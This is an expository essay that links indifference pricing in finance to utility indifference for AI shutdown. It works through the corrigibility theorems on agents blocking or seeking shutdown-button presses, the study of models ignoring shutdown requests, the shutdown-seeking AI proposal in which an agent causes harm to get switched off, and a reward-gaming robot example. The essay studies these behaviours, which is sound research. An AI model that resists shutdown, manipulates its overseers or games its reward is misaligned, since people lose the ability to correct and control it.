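# Indifference pricing in finance and indifference to shutdown in AI agents

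## Pricing a risk that cannot be hedged, and the off-switch problem

Indifference pricing is a method in mathematical finance for valuing a contract whose risk trading cannot fully remove. The value is the payment that leaves an investor as well off with the contract as without it. AI safety research has a similar method called utility indifference, which aims to keep an artificial agent from resisting its own shutdown. It adds a reward for shutdown, sized so that the agent expects as much from stopping as from continuing. No published work appears to compare the two methods in full, so any link drawn here without a named source is deduced from the definitions.

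### What a gamble is worth

Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The classical value of the ticket is its average payoff, $50. *Probabilistic aspects of finance* (Föllmer and Schied, 2013) traces this answer to Jacob Bernoulli, and the amendment that people usually want a discount for bearing risk to Daniel Bernoulli. Economists represent that attitude with a utility function U, which assigns a number to every level of wealth. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the outcomes. A risk-averse investor's U rises more and more slowly as wealth grows, so losing a dollar hurts her more than gaining one helps.

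Suppose the investor owns only the ticket, and her utility U is the square root of her wealth. Heads gives her a utility of 10 and tails gives her 0, so her expected utility is 5. A sure $25 also gives her a utility of 5, so $25 is her certainty equivalent for the ticket, the certain sum she finds as good as the gamble. Someone with a more sharply curved U would accept a smaller sum.

### Replication, and markets where it fails

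The ticket is an example of a claim, a contract whose payoff depends on an uncertain future event. For many claims in financial markets, the investor's attitude to risk does not affect the price. Suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 tomorrow, and anyone can borrow overnight without interest. An option to buy the share tomorrow for $100 pays $20 if the share rises and nothing if it falls. An investor can match these payoffs by buying two thirds of a share with $60 of borrowed money and $6.67 of their own. If the share rises, the holding is worth $80, which leaves $20 after the loan is repaid. If it falls, the holding is worth $60, which is just enough to repay the loan.

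A hedge is a trade whose gains offset some or all of the risk in a claim. This hedge is perfect because it replicates the claim, so the option's price must be $6.67. If a buyer offered $8, a seller could spend $6.67 of that on the portfolio and keep the remaining $1.33 at no risk. At any price below $6.67, the opposite trade makes a riskless profit.

That calculation used neither a utility function nor the actual chance that the share will rise. The price is still an expected payoff, but under artificial probabilities. If the rise has probability one third, the option's expected payoff is $6.67 and the share's expected value tomorrow is its price today, $100. Probabilities that reproduce market prices like this form a pricing measure. Chen and Kay (2026) emphasise in *Historical Developments in Probability Measures for Asset Pricing* that these probabilities are prices expressed in another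 form and need not match any observed frequency. A market is complete when trading can replicate every claim. It then has only one pricing measure, and every claim has one price.

The market is no longer complete if the share has a third possible value tomorrow, an unchanged $100. No mix of shares and cash then matches the option's payoff in all three cases. A pricing measure can assign a rise any probability between zero and one third, with suitable probabilities for the other two outcomes, so the option can trade at any price between $0 and $6.67 without offering a riskless profit. A market like this, where trading the available assets cannot reproduce some claims, is called incomplete. Föllmer and Schied attribute incompleteness in general to having more sources of uncertainty than traded instruments. Real markets also have transaction costs, restrictions on what investors may hold, and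 assets nobody can trade, which is why Henderson and Hobson (2004), in *Utility Indifference Pricing*, treat complete models as only an approximation.

A seller could charge the highest price in the range, which is enough to buy a portfolio that covers the payoff whatever happens. Practitioners usually find this too conservative because it can tie up a lot of capital. If no traded asset moves with the coin, no price between $0 and $100 for the coin-toss ticket allows a riskless profit. The top of the range is then $100, which is an absurd price for a ticket that pays $100 half the time. Indifference pricing narrows the range by bringing back the investor's preferences.

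### The indifference price

Suppose the investor has $100 in cash and can buy the ticket. If she declines, her utility is 10. If she buys it for $43.75, she ends with $156.25 on heads and $56.25 on tails. The square roots are 12.5 and 7.5, and their average is again 10, so $43.75 is the most she would pay. If she instead sells such a ticket, promising someone $100 on heads, the same arithmetic shows that the least she would accept is $56.25. The two prices differ because she takes on risk whether she buys or sells, and she wants a better price for bearing it.

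An investor with access to a market can also trade to soften the risk, so the comparison has to be between the best she can do in each case. Write V(x, k) for the highest expected utility she can reach by trading from initial wealth x while holding k units of the claim. The buyer's indifference price p is the solution of

V(x − p, 1) = V(x, 0).

On the left, she has paid p, holds the claim and trades as well as she can with the claim in mind. On the right, she has kept her money and trades as well as she can without the claim. Finding p therefore means solving two optimisation problems, and comparing the two trading strategies shows how she partly hedges the claim. If the claim can be replicated, p is the cost of replicating it.

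Hodges and Neuberger brought the idea into option pricing in 1989, in a paper on transaction costs. *Optimal Investment with an Unbounded Random Endowment and Utility-Based Pricing* (2007) lists that paper as the first reference to it in mathematical finance. Henderson and Hobson credit Hodges and Neuberger with extending the certainty equivalent from a single static gamble to an investor who trades through time. Actuaries had a similar rule for setting premiums.

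An indifference price is a limit on what one person will pay, and a deal may happen at a price well within that limit or not at all. *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives Via Minimization of Risk Measures* (2007) makes this point for the buyer, whose indifference price is an upper bound rather than a forecast of a transaction. Two copies of the investor above would never trade the ticket with each other, because the buyer would pay at most $43.75 and the seller would accept no less than $56.25.

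### The shutdown problem

An AI agent can also maximise expected utility, where utility now measures how well things go according to the agent's goals. Suppose that an agent assigns a utility of 10 to finishing its work and 0 to being shut down, and that it expects its programmers to press the off switch with probability 30%. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected utility is 7. If it can disable the switch, and doing so reduces its utility by 1, its expected utility is 9, so it disables the switch. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's version of this argument: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The argument doesn't depend on a fear of death or on the kind of work the agent does.

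In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) base what researchers now call the shutdown problem on the claim that almost any utility function gives an agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it can achieve more of whatever it values by continuing to run. They grant that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button, but they worry about agents capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, talking the programmers out of pressing the button, or building a successor without one.

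How widely "almost any" applies is open to dispute. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that an agent may have many goals at once, including respect for human preferences, and that staying switched on may serve one of them without serving the whole set. This seems right, and it means the argument needs premises about what agents value and how strongly. The objection does not change the calculation for an agent whose total utility is higher if it keeps running than if it stops.

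Tests of current models find some resistance to shutdown, mostly at low rates. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding work, gave seven models a way to verify who had sent them, and ran 63,000 trials. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks, and the highest rate for any one model on a single set was 11.7%. Some models carried on after confirming that the request was genuine. Several cited unfinished work, though the reasons models give may not be what caused the behaviour.

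The 2015 paper works with two sets of goals. The normal utility, U_N, is what the agent pursues if nobody presses the button, and the shutdown utility, U_S, is what it pursues once somebody has. Press is the event that somebody presses it. The task is to combine U_N and U_S into one utility function that meets at least five desiderata:

1. The agent has an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
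3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to bring about a press in some other way.
4. It has an incentive to build subagents and successors only in so far as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues knew of no solution that met all five. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) later explained part of the difficulty. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five across a broad class of environments in which the agent can, among other options, permanently rewrite its own reward. The paper instead gives safety separate rewards, which take strict priority over the task.

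Utility indifference has a more modest aim, which is to remove the agent's incentives to prevent or cause a press. An agent that values shutdown too little will try to prevent a press, and one that values it too much will try to cause one. In the example above, if shutdown is also worth 10, the agent expects 10 whatever the probability of a press, and it would only lose 1 by disabling the switch. The compensating reward is the utility that must be added to shutdown to make the two outcomes equal. Soares and colleagues describe it as a bonus that makes up for what the agent would have achieved without a press, combined with a penalty that cancels what it expects to gain from the shutdown itself.

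*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) had proposed the adjustment five years earlier, for an AI with explosives attached and a person holding the detonator. An AI that valued exploding and not exploding equally would have no reason to seize the detonator. The same method can be used to change an agent as well as to stop it. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), designers replace one reward function with another and add a corrective reward that compensates the agent for what it would have received under the old one.

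### The same equation in two settings

Both definitions set a payment so that two optimised values are equal. The investor's price is the amount at which the best expected utility she can reach by paying it and taking the claim equals the best she can reach by doing neither. The agent's compensation is the amount at which the agent can expect as much after a press, compensation included, as it can if no press comes, assuming it acts as well as it can from then on in both cases. The definitions differ in three ways that affect how much of the financial theory carries over.

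The investor is compensated in money and values it with a curved utility function, which is why the same ticket had a buyer's price of $43.75 and a seller's price of $56.25. The agent is compensated directly in utility, so its compensation is the difference between two expected values, and risk aversion creates no gap between the amount that makes up for a press and the amount that would offset its absence. But utility has no unit outside the agent. Multiplying U_S by ten or adding a constant to it leaves the preferences it encodes unchanged. Yet, as Soares and colleagues point out, the choice of scale and constant matters once U_S and U_N are combined in one function, because it can determine whether the agent avoids the button or seeks it.

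The investor also takes the event as given, since nothing she does changes the coin. Someone who owns a fire policy and might burn down the house is closer to the agent's position, but the definition of V excludes that case. The probability of Press, by contrast, depends on what the agent does first. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event unriggable if its expected probability is the same under every policy the agent could follow, and riggable otherwise. Their example is a robot at a concert that hands out over-18 wristbands at the door and later serves drinks. It loses a point for each wristband error a human catches, which is rare, and gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. Judging ages honestly earns it about 0.5 points per guest, while giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so it gives everyone a wristband. In his original paper, Armstrong avoided this problem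 by preferring a quantum measurement as the trigger, so that the probability would stay constant. A button pressed by a human doesn't guarantee a constant probability, so the agent's compensation has to remove the motive for tampering with the odds, which an indifference price doesn't have to do.

Finally, the investor's payment involves a counterparty, who has limits of their own and can refuse a bad deal or hold her to one she has signed. The agent's compensation is a term that programmers write into its goals. Nobody gives up anything to provide it, so there is no counterparty to limit its size or enforce it. Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that an agent could delete their corrective reward without changing its expected reward, which makes the arrangement unstable. They suggest setting the correction very slightly too high, so that the agent has some reason to keep it.

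## An option on an asset that cannot be traded

Some claims depend on an asset that their holder cannot buy or sell. An executive may own options on her company's shares while insider-trading rules stop her from trading those shares, and an energy firm may hold a contract whose payout depends on a weather index. Either could still offset part of the risk by trading a related asset. Henderson and Hobson treat pricing such a claim as one of two standard problems in indifference pricing, and it is one of the few with an explicit solution. The smallest version of the problem has one period and four possible outcomes.

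### The problem

A share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $80 tomorrow, with equal probability. The interest rate is zero. A second asset, which the investor cannot trade, rises with probability 0.8 if the share rises and 0.2 if the share falls; otherwise it falls. A claim on the second asset pays $10 if that asset rises and nothing if it falls.

The claim pays out half the time, so its average payoff is $5. The share is a useful but imperfect hedge, since the two assets move in the same direction 80% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.6. Henderson and Hobson trace models of this kind to Smith and Nau, in *Valuing Risky Projects*, who combined option pricing with decision analysis. Musiela and Zariphopoulou (2004), in *A valuation algorithm for indifference prices in incomplete markets*, later solved the four-outcome model in full for an investor with exponential utility,

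U(w) = −e^(−γw),

where w is her final wealth and γ measures her risk aversion. The values are all negative, but they rise towards zero as wealth grows, and they rise more and more slowly. Here γ is 0.1 per dollar.

### Solving for the buyer's price

Start with the investor who declines the claim. She has x dollars and chooses a number of shares, a, to hold overnight. Her wealth tomorrow is x + 20a if the share rises and x − 20a if it falls, so her expected utility is

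−e^(−γx) × ½(e^(−2a) + e^(2a)).

She wants the part after the multiplication sign to be as small as possible. Its minimum is 1, at a = 0, so the best she can do is V(x, 0) = −e^(−γx). The share offers no average gain, so a risk-averse investor has no reason to hold it by itself.

Now suppose that she pays p for the claim. Each of the two terms picks up a factor for what the claim might pay in that case:

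- If the share rises, the factor is A = 0.8e^(−1) + 0.2 = 0.494.
- If the share falls, the factor is B = 0.2e^(−1) + 0.8 = 0.874.

Her expected utility is then

−e^(−γ(x − p)) × ½(A e^(−2a) + B e^(2a)).

The best a makes the two terms in the bracket equal, which gives a = ¼ log(A/B) = −0.142, using natural logarithms. She therefore sells short about a seventh of a share: she borrows it, sells it today and buys it back tomorrow. The part after the multiplication sign falls to √(AB), or 0.657. Setting the two best expected utilities equal gives e^(γp) × √(AB) = 1, so

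p = −(1/γ) × ½(log A + log B) = $4.20.

With other share prices and payoffs, the same steps lead to the general formula for one period:

p = −(1/γ) E_Q[log E(e^(−γC) | S)].

C is the claim's payoff and S is the share's final price. The inner expectation uses the real probabilities of C once S is known. The outer one uses the pricing measure Q, which here gives a rise probability one half, because $100 lies midway between $80 and $120. (Henderson and Hobson's 2004 survey prints the one-period buyer's formula without the two minus signs. Used as printed, it returns the seller's price.)

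The real probability that the share will rise doesn't appear in the formula. If it were 0.6 instead of 0.5, the claim's average payoff would go up to $5.60, but the investor would still pay $4.20. She would want to own some shares whether or not she bought the claim, and that opportunity improves both sides of the equation by the same factor. She can already get exposure to the share by trading it directly, so she has no reason to pay extra to get it through the claim.

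### What the hedge does

Musiela and Zariphopoulou read the formula as a two-step calculation. Once the share's price is known, the only remaining risk is whether the second asset rose, and nothing the investor can trade offsets it. She first values that risk at its certainty equivalent, which is $7.05 if the share has risen and $1.35 if it has fallen. These two amounts depend only on the share, so she can then treat them as the payoffs of an ordinary claim on it and price that claim by replication, which gives $4.20, the average of the two.

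Risk aversion enters only in the first step, and reversing the steps would give a different answer. The short position connects them. It loses $2.85 if the share rises and gains $2.85 if it falls, which brings $7.05 and $1.35 to the same $4.20. After paying for the claim, the investor faces these gains and losses:

| Share | Second asset | Probability | Without the hedge | With the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
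| Rises | Rises | 0.4 | +$5.80 | +$2.95 |
| Rises | Falls | 0.1 | −$4.20 | −$7.05 |
| Falls | Rises | 0.1 | +$5.80 | +$8.65 |
| Falls | Falls | 0.4 | −$4.20 | −$1.35 |

The hedge makes the worst outcome worse, because she can now lose on both the claim and the short position. But that happens only one time in ten, and the variance of her result drops from 25 to 16. Without access to the share, her price would be $3.80, her certainty equivalent for a 50% chance of $10. Being able to hedge is therefore worth 40 cents to her.

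With the hedge, she gains $0.80 on average as a reward for the risk she still bears. *Remarks on hedging and numeraire consistency in an incomplete binomial model* (Musiela and Zariphopoulou, 2002) shows that for small γ this reward is roughly half of γ times the average variance that remains once the share's price is known. Here that is ½ × 0.1 × 16, or $0.80.

### Selling, buying two, and buying very little

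The seller's price solves V(x + p, −1) = V(x, 0), and the derivation is the same except that the signs on γ are reversed:

p = (1/γ) E_Q[log E(e^(γC) | S)] = $5.80.

The seller's price is as far above $5 as the buyer's price is below it, because buyer and seller bear equal and opposite risks here. Without the share to hedge with, the buyer's price would be $3.80 and the seller's $6.20. Hedging narrows the gap from $2.40 to $1.60, but only a perfect hedge would close it.

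Two units of the claim are worth $6.83 to the buyer, less than twice the $4.20 that one unit is worth. The second unit adds only $2.63 because it pays out in exactly the same circumstances as the first. Doubling the position quadruples its variance, and the discount for risk grows almost as fast, from $0.80 to $3.17. Indifference prices are non-linear in the sense that the price of a position is not the number of units times the price of one.

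This rules out the familiar shortcut of picking a single pricing measure in an incomplete market and valuing every claim at its expected payoff under it, because an expected payoff always doubles when the payoff doubles. Musiela and Zariphopoulou conclude in their paper on the valuation algorithm that no such linear rule is compatible with utility-based pricing. *Statistical modeling of SOFR term structure* (2025), which prices derivatives on a US overnight interest rate, also notes that a fixed pricing measure implies linear prices, while the prices seen in practice are not linear.

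The price also depends on what the investor already holds. Someone who owns one unit would pay $2.63 for another, while someone who has sold one would pay $5.80 to buy it back and remove the risk. Henderson and Hobson assume throughout their survey that the investor starts with no such exposure, and note that some of their conclusions depend on this assumption.

For very small quantities the discount nearly disappears. A tenth of a unit is worth about 49 cents, or $4.92 per unit, and the price per unit approaches $5 as the quantity shrinks. This limit is the marginal price, which Henderson and Hobson credit to Mark Davis among others. It equals the expected payoff under Q, so it is linear. In this example it is the same for buyer and seller and doesn't depend on γ.

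Lowering the investor's risk aversion, γ, has the same effect as shrinking the position. As γ approaches zero, the buyer's and seller's prices for a whole unit both approach $5. An agent compensated in utility is already at that limit, but it has no market to supply the probabilities Q, so it must use its own probabilities to calculate expected values.

### When the claim can be replicated

Suppose instead that the second asset rises exactly when the share does. The investor can now replicate the claim for $5 by buying a quarter of a share with $20 of borrowed money and $5 of her own.

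The indifference formula gives the same price. Once S is known, C is known too, so the logarithm undoes the exponential and leaves only E_Q[C] = $5. Because the investor doesn't have to bear any risk, the price doesn't depend on risk aversion, and an investor with γ = 10 would pay the same as one with γ = 0.001. The buyer's and seller's prices are equal, and two units cost exactly twice as much as one.

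When only part of a claim can be replicated, the indifference price still includes that part at its market price. If the original contract also paid $10 whenever the share rose, the buyer's price would go up by exactly $5, to $9.20. Musiela and Zariphopoulou prove that this holds for any component that depends only on the traded asset. The investor's preferences therefore affect only the price of the risk that trading cannot remove.

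### Continuous trading and the factor 1 − ρ²

In the continuous-time version, the share and the second asset both follow random paths, and the investor can adjust her hedge at every moment. The correlation between their random movements is ρ. For a claim whose payoff C depends only on the second asset's value at time T, Henderson and Hobson give the buyer's price of k units as

p(k) = −[e^(−rT) / (γ(1 − ρ²))] × log E_Q[e^(−kγ(1 − ρ²)C)].

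Here r is the interest rate, and the first factor discounts a future payment to today. Under Q, the share's expected return equals the interest rate, and the part of the second asset's randomness that is independent of the share is unchanged.

Apart from discounting, this is the certainty equivalent of an investor whose risk aversion is γ(1 − ρ²) instead of γ. Each random movement of the second asset is ρ times the share's movement plus √(1 − ρ²) times a movement independent of the share. Trading the share can cancel the first part but not the second, which accounts for a fraction 1 − ρ² of the variance. If ρ is zero, trading the share doesn't help, and the investor's effective risk aversion is γ. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, the effective risk aversion goes to zero and the price becomes an expected payoff under Q.

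The four-outcome example has a correlation of 0.6, so 1 − ρ² is 0.64, which matches the 64% of the variance (16 out of 25) that the hedge left. With ρ = 0.6 and an even chance of the $10 payoff under Q, the continuous-time formula gives $4.21, only a cent more than the one-period answer.

A hedge that looks very good can still leave a good deal of risk. A correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance but 44% of the standard deviation, which is measured in dollars. Monoyios (2018), in *Optimal Investment, Valuation and Hedging*, points out that traders may still treat a closely correlated asset as a perfect stand-in. He compares that strategy with the optimal hedge for an investor who has sold an option to sell the untraded asset at a fixed price. Over 10,000 simulated price histories, the optimal hedge's results had a higher mean, a higher median and a lower standard deviation. In the four-outcome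 example, treating the traded asset as a perfect stand-in would mean selling short a quarter of a share instead of a seventh, which would leave a variance of 20 instead of 16.

### Where the method runs out

The investor's wealth x cancelled because an extra dollar multiplies exponential utility by a constant factor. As a result, adding a sure dollar to a gamble raises its certainty equivalent by exactly a dollar. *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Stopping Problems in Discrete Time* (2017) cites a result that essentially only linear and exponential utilities have this property. With any other utility, the price depends on how rich the buyer is. The square-root investor would pay $43.75 for the coin-toss ticket if she had $100 and $49.94 if she had $10,000.

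Henderson and Hobson call exponential utility a strong assumption because investors with different wealth are unlikely to value a claim identically. They see an advantage in letting the price depend on wealth, since a trader's current position could well affect what she is willing to pay. But this makes the mathematics much harder. For power utility, a common alternative, they know of no exact solution to the untraded-asset problem and rely on approximations for small quantities of the claim.

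Exponential utility also fails to give some sellers a finite price. Suppose an investor sells a call option, a right to buy the untraded asset later at a fixed price, and the asset follows the standard lognormal model. Her possible loss is unlimited. Exponential utility weights a loss of L by e^(γL), which grows faster than the probability of very large losses shrinks. Unless her hedge is perfect, her expected utility is therefore minus infinity whatever she is paid, and her indifference price is infinite. Her price per unit stays infinite however few options she sells, whereas the buyer's marginal price is finite. The $10 claim avoids this problem only because its payoff is capped. Henderson and Hobson suggest using a utility function that penalises negative wealth less severely.

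Explicit formulas are rare even with exponential utility. In *An example of indifference prices under exponential preferences*, Musiela and Zariphopoulou (2004) derive the seller's version of the continuous-time formula and explain that the traded asset must follow the lognormal model and the payoff must not depend on that asset. If either condition fails, the step that makes the equation solvable no longer works. Henderson and Hobson extend the formula to the sum of a claim on the traded asset and a claim on the non-traded one, but in 2004 they left the price of a general claim on both assets as an open problem.

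Practitioners therefore often compute these prices numerically. *Bridging Stochastic Control and Deep Hedging* (2026) trains neural networks to trade. It then estimates an option seller's price from simulated profits with and without the option, using price paths that were not used in training. *Optimal Operation and Valuation of Electricity Storages in Intraday Markets* (2025) applies the same definition to the rent a trader would pay for a battery, and exponential utility again simplifies the calculation.

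### The assumptions behind the price

Besides exponential utility, the $4.20 price depends on four assumptions, each of which can fail for an agent with a shutdown button.

1. The investor cannot influence the event. If she could make the second asset rise after buying the claim, it would be worth $10 to her. A seller who had charged $5.80 would lose $4.20 on the contract, before counting his hedge. The conditional probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 enter the calculation as fixed numbers, and the only thing she chooses is how many shares to hold.

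2. She has one utility function, and it stays the same from the purchase to the payoff. If γ doubled to 0.2 just after she had paid $4.20, the claim would be worth only $3.42 to her. Over several periods, Musiela, Sokolova and Zariphopoulou (2008), in *Indifference valuation in incomplete binomial models*, obtain prices that agree across dates, but they do so for an investor whose γ never changes.

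3. She knows the probabilities. If the second asset's chances of rising were 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.8 and 0.2, its average payoff would still be $5, but the share would be a poorer hedge and the claim would be worth $3.84. In the continuous-time model the price also depends on the untraded asset's expected growth, whereas Monoyios notes that a perfect hedge requires no knowledge of growth rates. With no probabilities at all, the absence of riskless profits would only place the price between $0 and $10.

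4. The payment is in money, and so is everything else in the calculation. Her risk aversion of 0.1 is a rate per dollar, so it would be 0.001 per cent. Musiela and Zariphopoulou show in their 2002 paper that changing the unit leaves the price alone only if γ changes to match. If she counted her wealth in shares instead of dollars, her γ would have to be 12 when the share ends at $120 and 8 when it ends at $80.

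## A shutdown button with a compensating reward

The investor who paid $4.20 for her claim could not influence whether it paid out. Armstrong's original method for making an AI indifferent to its own destruction similarly assumes that the AI cannot influence whether the explosives go off, since a random event decides that. Soares and colleagues drop this assumption and let their agent act on the shutdown button before anyone decides whether to press it.

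### Rescaling utility around a random event

Armstrong's method makes an AI value being blown up exactly as much as a successful rebellion, without the designers having to know what utility it assigns to rebellion. If they knew that utility, they could set the two equal by hand, but Armstrong remarks that they would then want to set the utility of rebellion to zero or minus infinity straight away. In his method, the detonator contains a random event X, ideally a quantum measurement, which returns 1 almost every time and 0 otherwise. The explosives go off if X is 1. The designers then adjust the AI's utility function u so that the AI expects the same utility from either result.

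The adjustment compares only worlds that share the same history up to X. For a given history, let U(E₀) be the AI's expected utility if X returns 0, and U(E₁) its expected utility if X returns 1. Worlds in which X returns 0 keep their old utility. Worlds in which X returns 1 get a new one:

v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Suppose the AI's work has gone well, so that it expects 10 if X returns 0. If X returns 1, it expects either 3 or 1 with equal chance, for an average of 2, depending on how much of its work survives the blast. The adjustment adds 8 to both values, making them 11 and 9, which average 10. The AI still prefers the blast that spares more of its work. If the work had gone badly and the AI expected only 4 without an explosion, the adjustment would add 2 instead of 8.

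Because the two averages are equal, the probability of a 1 does not affect the AI's expected utility or its decisions before X. The method fails if the AI learns that X cannot return 0, because it would then have to average over impossible worlds, which means dividing zero by zero. Avoiding this is a second reason to use a quantum measurement, besides keeping the probability constant.

In the discussion of Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader observed that the designers could get the same behaviour by giving X = 1 a prior probability of zero. Armstrong agreed, but thought it unwise to make an AI believe impossible things, especially one that could work out that humans had tampered with its beliefs. The reader also doubted that the explosives would help much, because an AI that ignored them would still expect that someone might cut the power, and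 so would keep appearing cooperative until it could survive every other countermeasure. Armstrong replied that the AI might at least deal with those other countermeasures first, which would give people some time.

### When the agent can influence the button

The model in the 2015 paper has three steps. First, the agent takes an action, a. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent sees what they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The probability that the programmers press the button can depend on a.

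The simplest way to combine the two sets of goals is to let the agent's utility be U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose U_S equals a fixed amount c if the agent shuts down after a press and is lower if it does anything else. Whatever c is, the agent shuts down once somebody has pressed the button. The problem arises before then, when the agent can still affect whether somebody presses it.

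Suppose the agent expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button, and Press has probability 0.5 if it leaves the button alone. It can lower that probability to 0.1, perhaps by reassuring the programmers, or raise it to 0.9, perhaps by alarming them. Either effort costs it 1, but only if nobody presses the button, because after a press it gets c regardless. Its expected utilities are:

| Shutdown payoff c | Leaves the button alone | Blocks the press | Seeks the press |
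|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

When shutdown is worth 0, the agent blocks the button, because a 90% chance of 9 is better than a 50% chance of 10. When shutdown is worth 20, the agent tries to get the button pressed. It leaves the button alone only when shutdown is worth 10.

Soares and colleagues prove both failures in general. Take any action that lowers the probability of Press at some cost to U_N. Their Theorem 1 shows that there is a threshold for c below which the agent prefers that action to leaving the button alone. The threshold is

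v − qχ/δ,

where v is what the agent gets if it manipulates and nobody presses the button, q is the chance of no press if it does not manipulate, χ is the cost, and δ is the change in probability. Here it is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4, or 7.75. Theorem 2 is the mirror image: for any costly action that makes a press more likely, there is a payoff above which the agent takes it. In the example the sign of the second term flips, and the threshold is 10.25.

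Some actions that fit these descriptions are harmless. An agent might put extra effort into making a subordinate machine easy to shut down, and its programmers might then feel less need to press the button. The theorems also don't depend on shutdown. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* derives the same results for a gambler who could win $100 or $10 and will accept a cut in the smaller prize in exchange for a good enough chance of the larger one.

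Any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 would keep this agent from interfering with the button, because interfering carries a penalty of 1. If the penalty were 0.1, the payoff would have to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. As the penalty approaches zero, the range narrows to 10.

### Making shutdown the goal on purpose

Soares and colleagues think that too high a payoff for shutdown could be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm so that its programmers press it. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) nevertheless propose building agents whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would do useful work because people control its access to shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson imagine keeping the button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. The AI earns access by completing tasks, but if it develops the dangerous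 ability to hack, it opens the safe and shuts itself down.

They see another advantage in the goal of shutting down, because an AI that has achieved it can do nothing more. An AI that wants to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep using resources to check and make spares.

They reply that the worry about manipulation shows how hard it is to design the AI's surroundings well, and that failures would be safe. If an AI meant to draw cute animals starts producing disturbing pictures to get itself switched off, its designers can switch it off and change the incentives for the next version. For example, a slow shutdown in response to misbehaviour could leave the AI too little computing power to go on manipulating anyone. They argue that a decisive objection would have to show that no suitable environment is possible, though they allow that none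 may be possible for superintelligent agents.

The critic's position requires designers to make honest work the easiest route to shutdown that the agent can think of, and a capable agent may think of routes they have missed. A first failure is also safe only if the agent does little harm to get attention. Thorstad's version of the shutdown problem also allows agents to cause shutdown requests, but for a narrower reason. He does not assume that encouraging shutdown is bad when an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

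Goldstein and Robinson say the main advantage of utility indifference over their own proposal is that it avoids manipulation. Its main disadvantage, in their view, is that it requires a precise balance between two sets of goals, which would be much harder to train than a simple reward for shutting down.

### Deriving the compensation

A fixed payoff of 10 works only if the designers know in advance what the agent will expect from its normal work, and only while that figure stays the same. An agent that wins the lottery, in an example from the 2015 paper, would suddenly have more to lose from a press. The value of a shutdown may also depend on what the agent did first, such as whether it built other machines that will not stop. Soares and colleagues therefore replace the fixed payoff with a correction f(a) that depends on the first action:

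- If nobody presses the button, U = U_N.
- If somebody does, U = U_S + f(a).

The correction has to make the two cases worth the same after every first action:

E[U_N | not pressed; a] = E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a).

Rearranging gives

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

The compensating reward has two terms, a bonus and a penalty. The bonus removes the agent's reason to block the shutdown button, and the penalty removes its reason to try to get the button pressed.

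If U_S is 0 in the running example, f is 10 when the agent leaves the button alone and 9 when it manipulates the button in either direction. If U_S is 20, f is −10 and −11. In both cases the agent expects 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from manipulating it, so the scale of U_S, which determined the results in the table above, no longer matters. With the fixed payoff of 10, the agent expected 9.9 from seeking the press, because being shut down usually spared it the loss from manipulating the button. Under f it takes the full loss even when it is shut down, because its compensation falls by the same amount.

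The definition looks circular. To compute f, one has to know what the agent will do after a press. That depends on U, and U contains f. But by the time the agent takes its second action, the first is in the past and f(a) is a fixed number. It adds the same amount to every option, so the best option is simply the best one according to U_S. The calculation can therefore run backwards from the end:

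1. For each first action, find the agent's best response to a press under U_S, and its best response to no press under U_N.
2. Use those responses to compute the two expectations, and subtract to get f(a).
3. Choose the first action with the highest expected U.

This would fail if f depended on the second action, because the agent could then raise its compensation through its response to the press. Both outcomes must also have nonzero probability after every first action. Otherwise, one of the conditional expectations is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero, as with the quantum detonator.

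An agent that acts over many steps needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Armstrong and O'Rourke's corrective reward has the same two parts, computed from the history when the agent's reward changes. With it, the agent acts as a pure maximiser of its old reward before the change and of its new reward afterwards. Armstrong had sought the same behaviour in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), for agents that learn their values from people. Such an agent may otherwise avoid asking a question because the answer would change its goals.

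### Three theorems about the compensated agent

By Theorem 3, once somebody has pressed the button, the agent acts exactly as an agent with utility U_S would. The proof is the same as the argument against circularity. Since f(a) adds the same constant to every remaining option, the agent chooses by U_S alone, and it shuts down if shutting down ranks highest under U_S.

Theorem 4 concerns the first action. Write v_N(a) for E[U_N | not pressed; a], and let P be the probability of Press after action a. The agent's expected utility is

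E[U; a] = (1 − P) × v_N(a) + P × (E[U_S | pressed; a] + f(a)).

The last bracket equals v_N(a) by the definition of f, so the whole expression is (1 − P) × v_N(a) + P × v_N(a) = v_N(a). P cancels, so the agent ranks its first actions by v_N alone and will not give up any v_N to change the probability of a press.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* illustrates this with a casino game. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue box, and a coin toss decides which box she wins. Before the toss, an attendant adjusts the blue box to match the red one. The player puts all $100 in the red box and has no reason to care how the coin lands.

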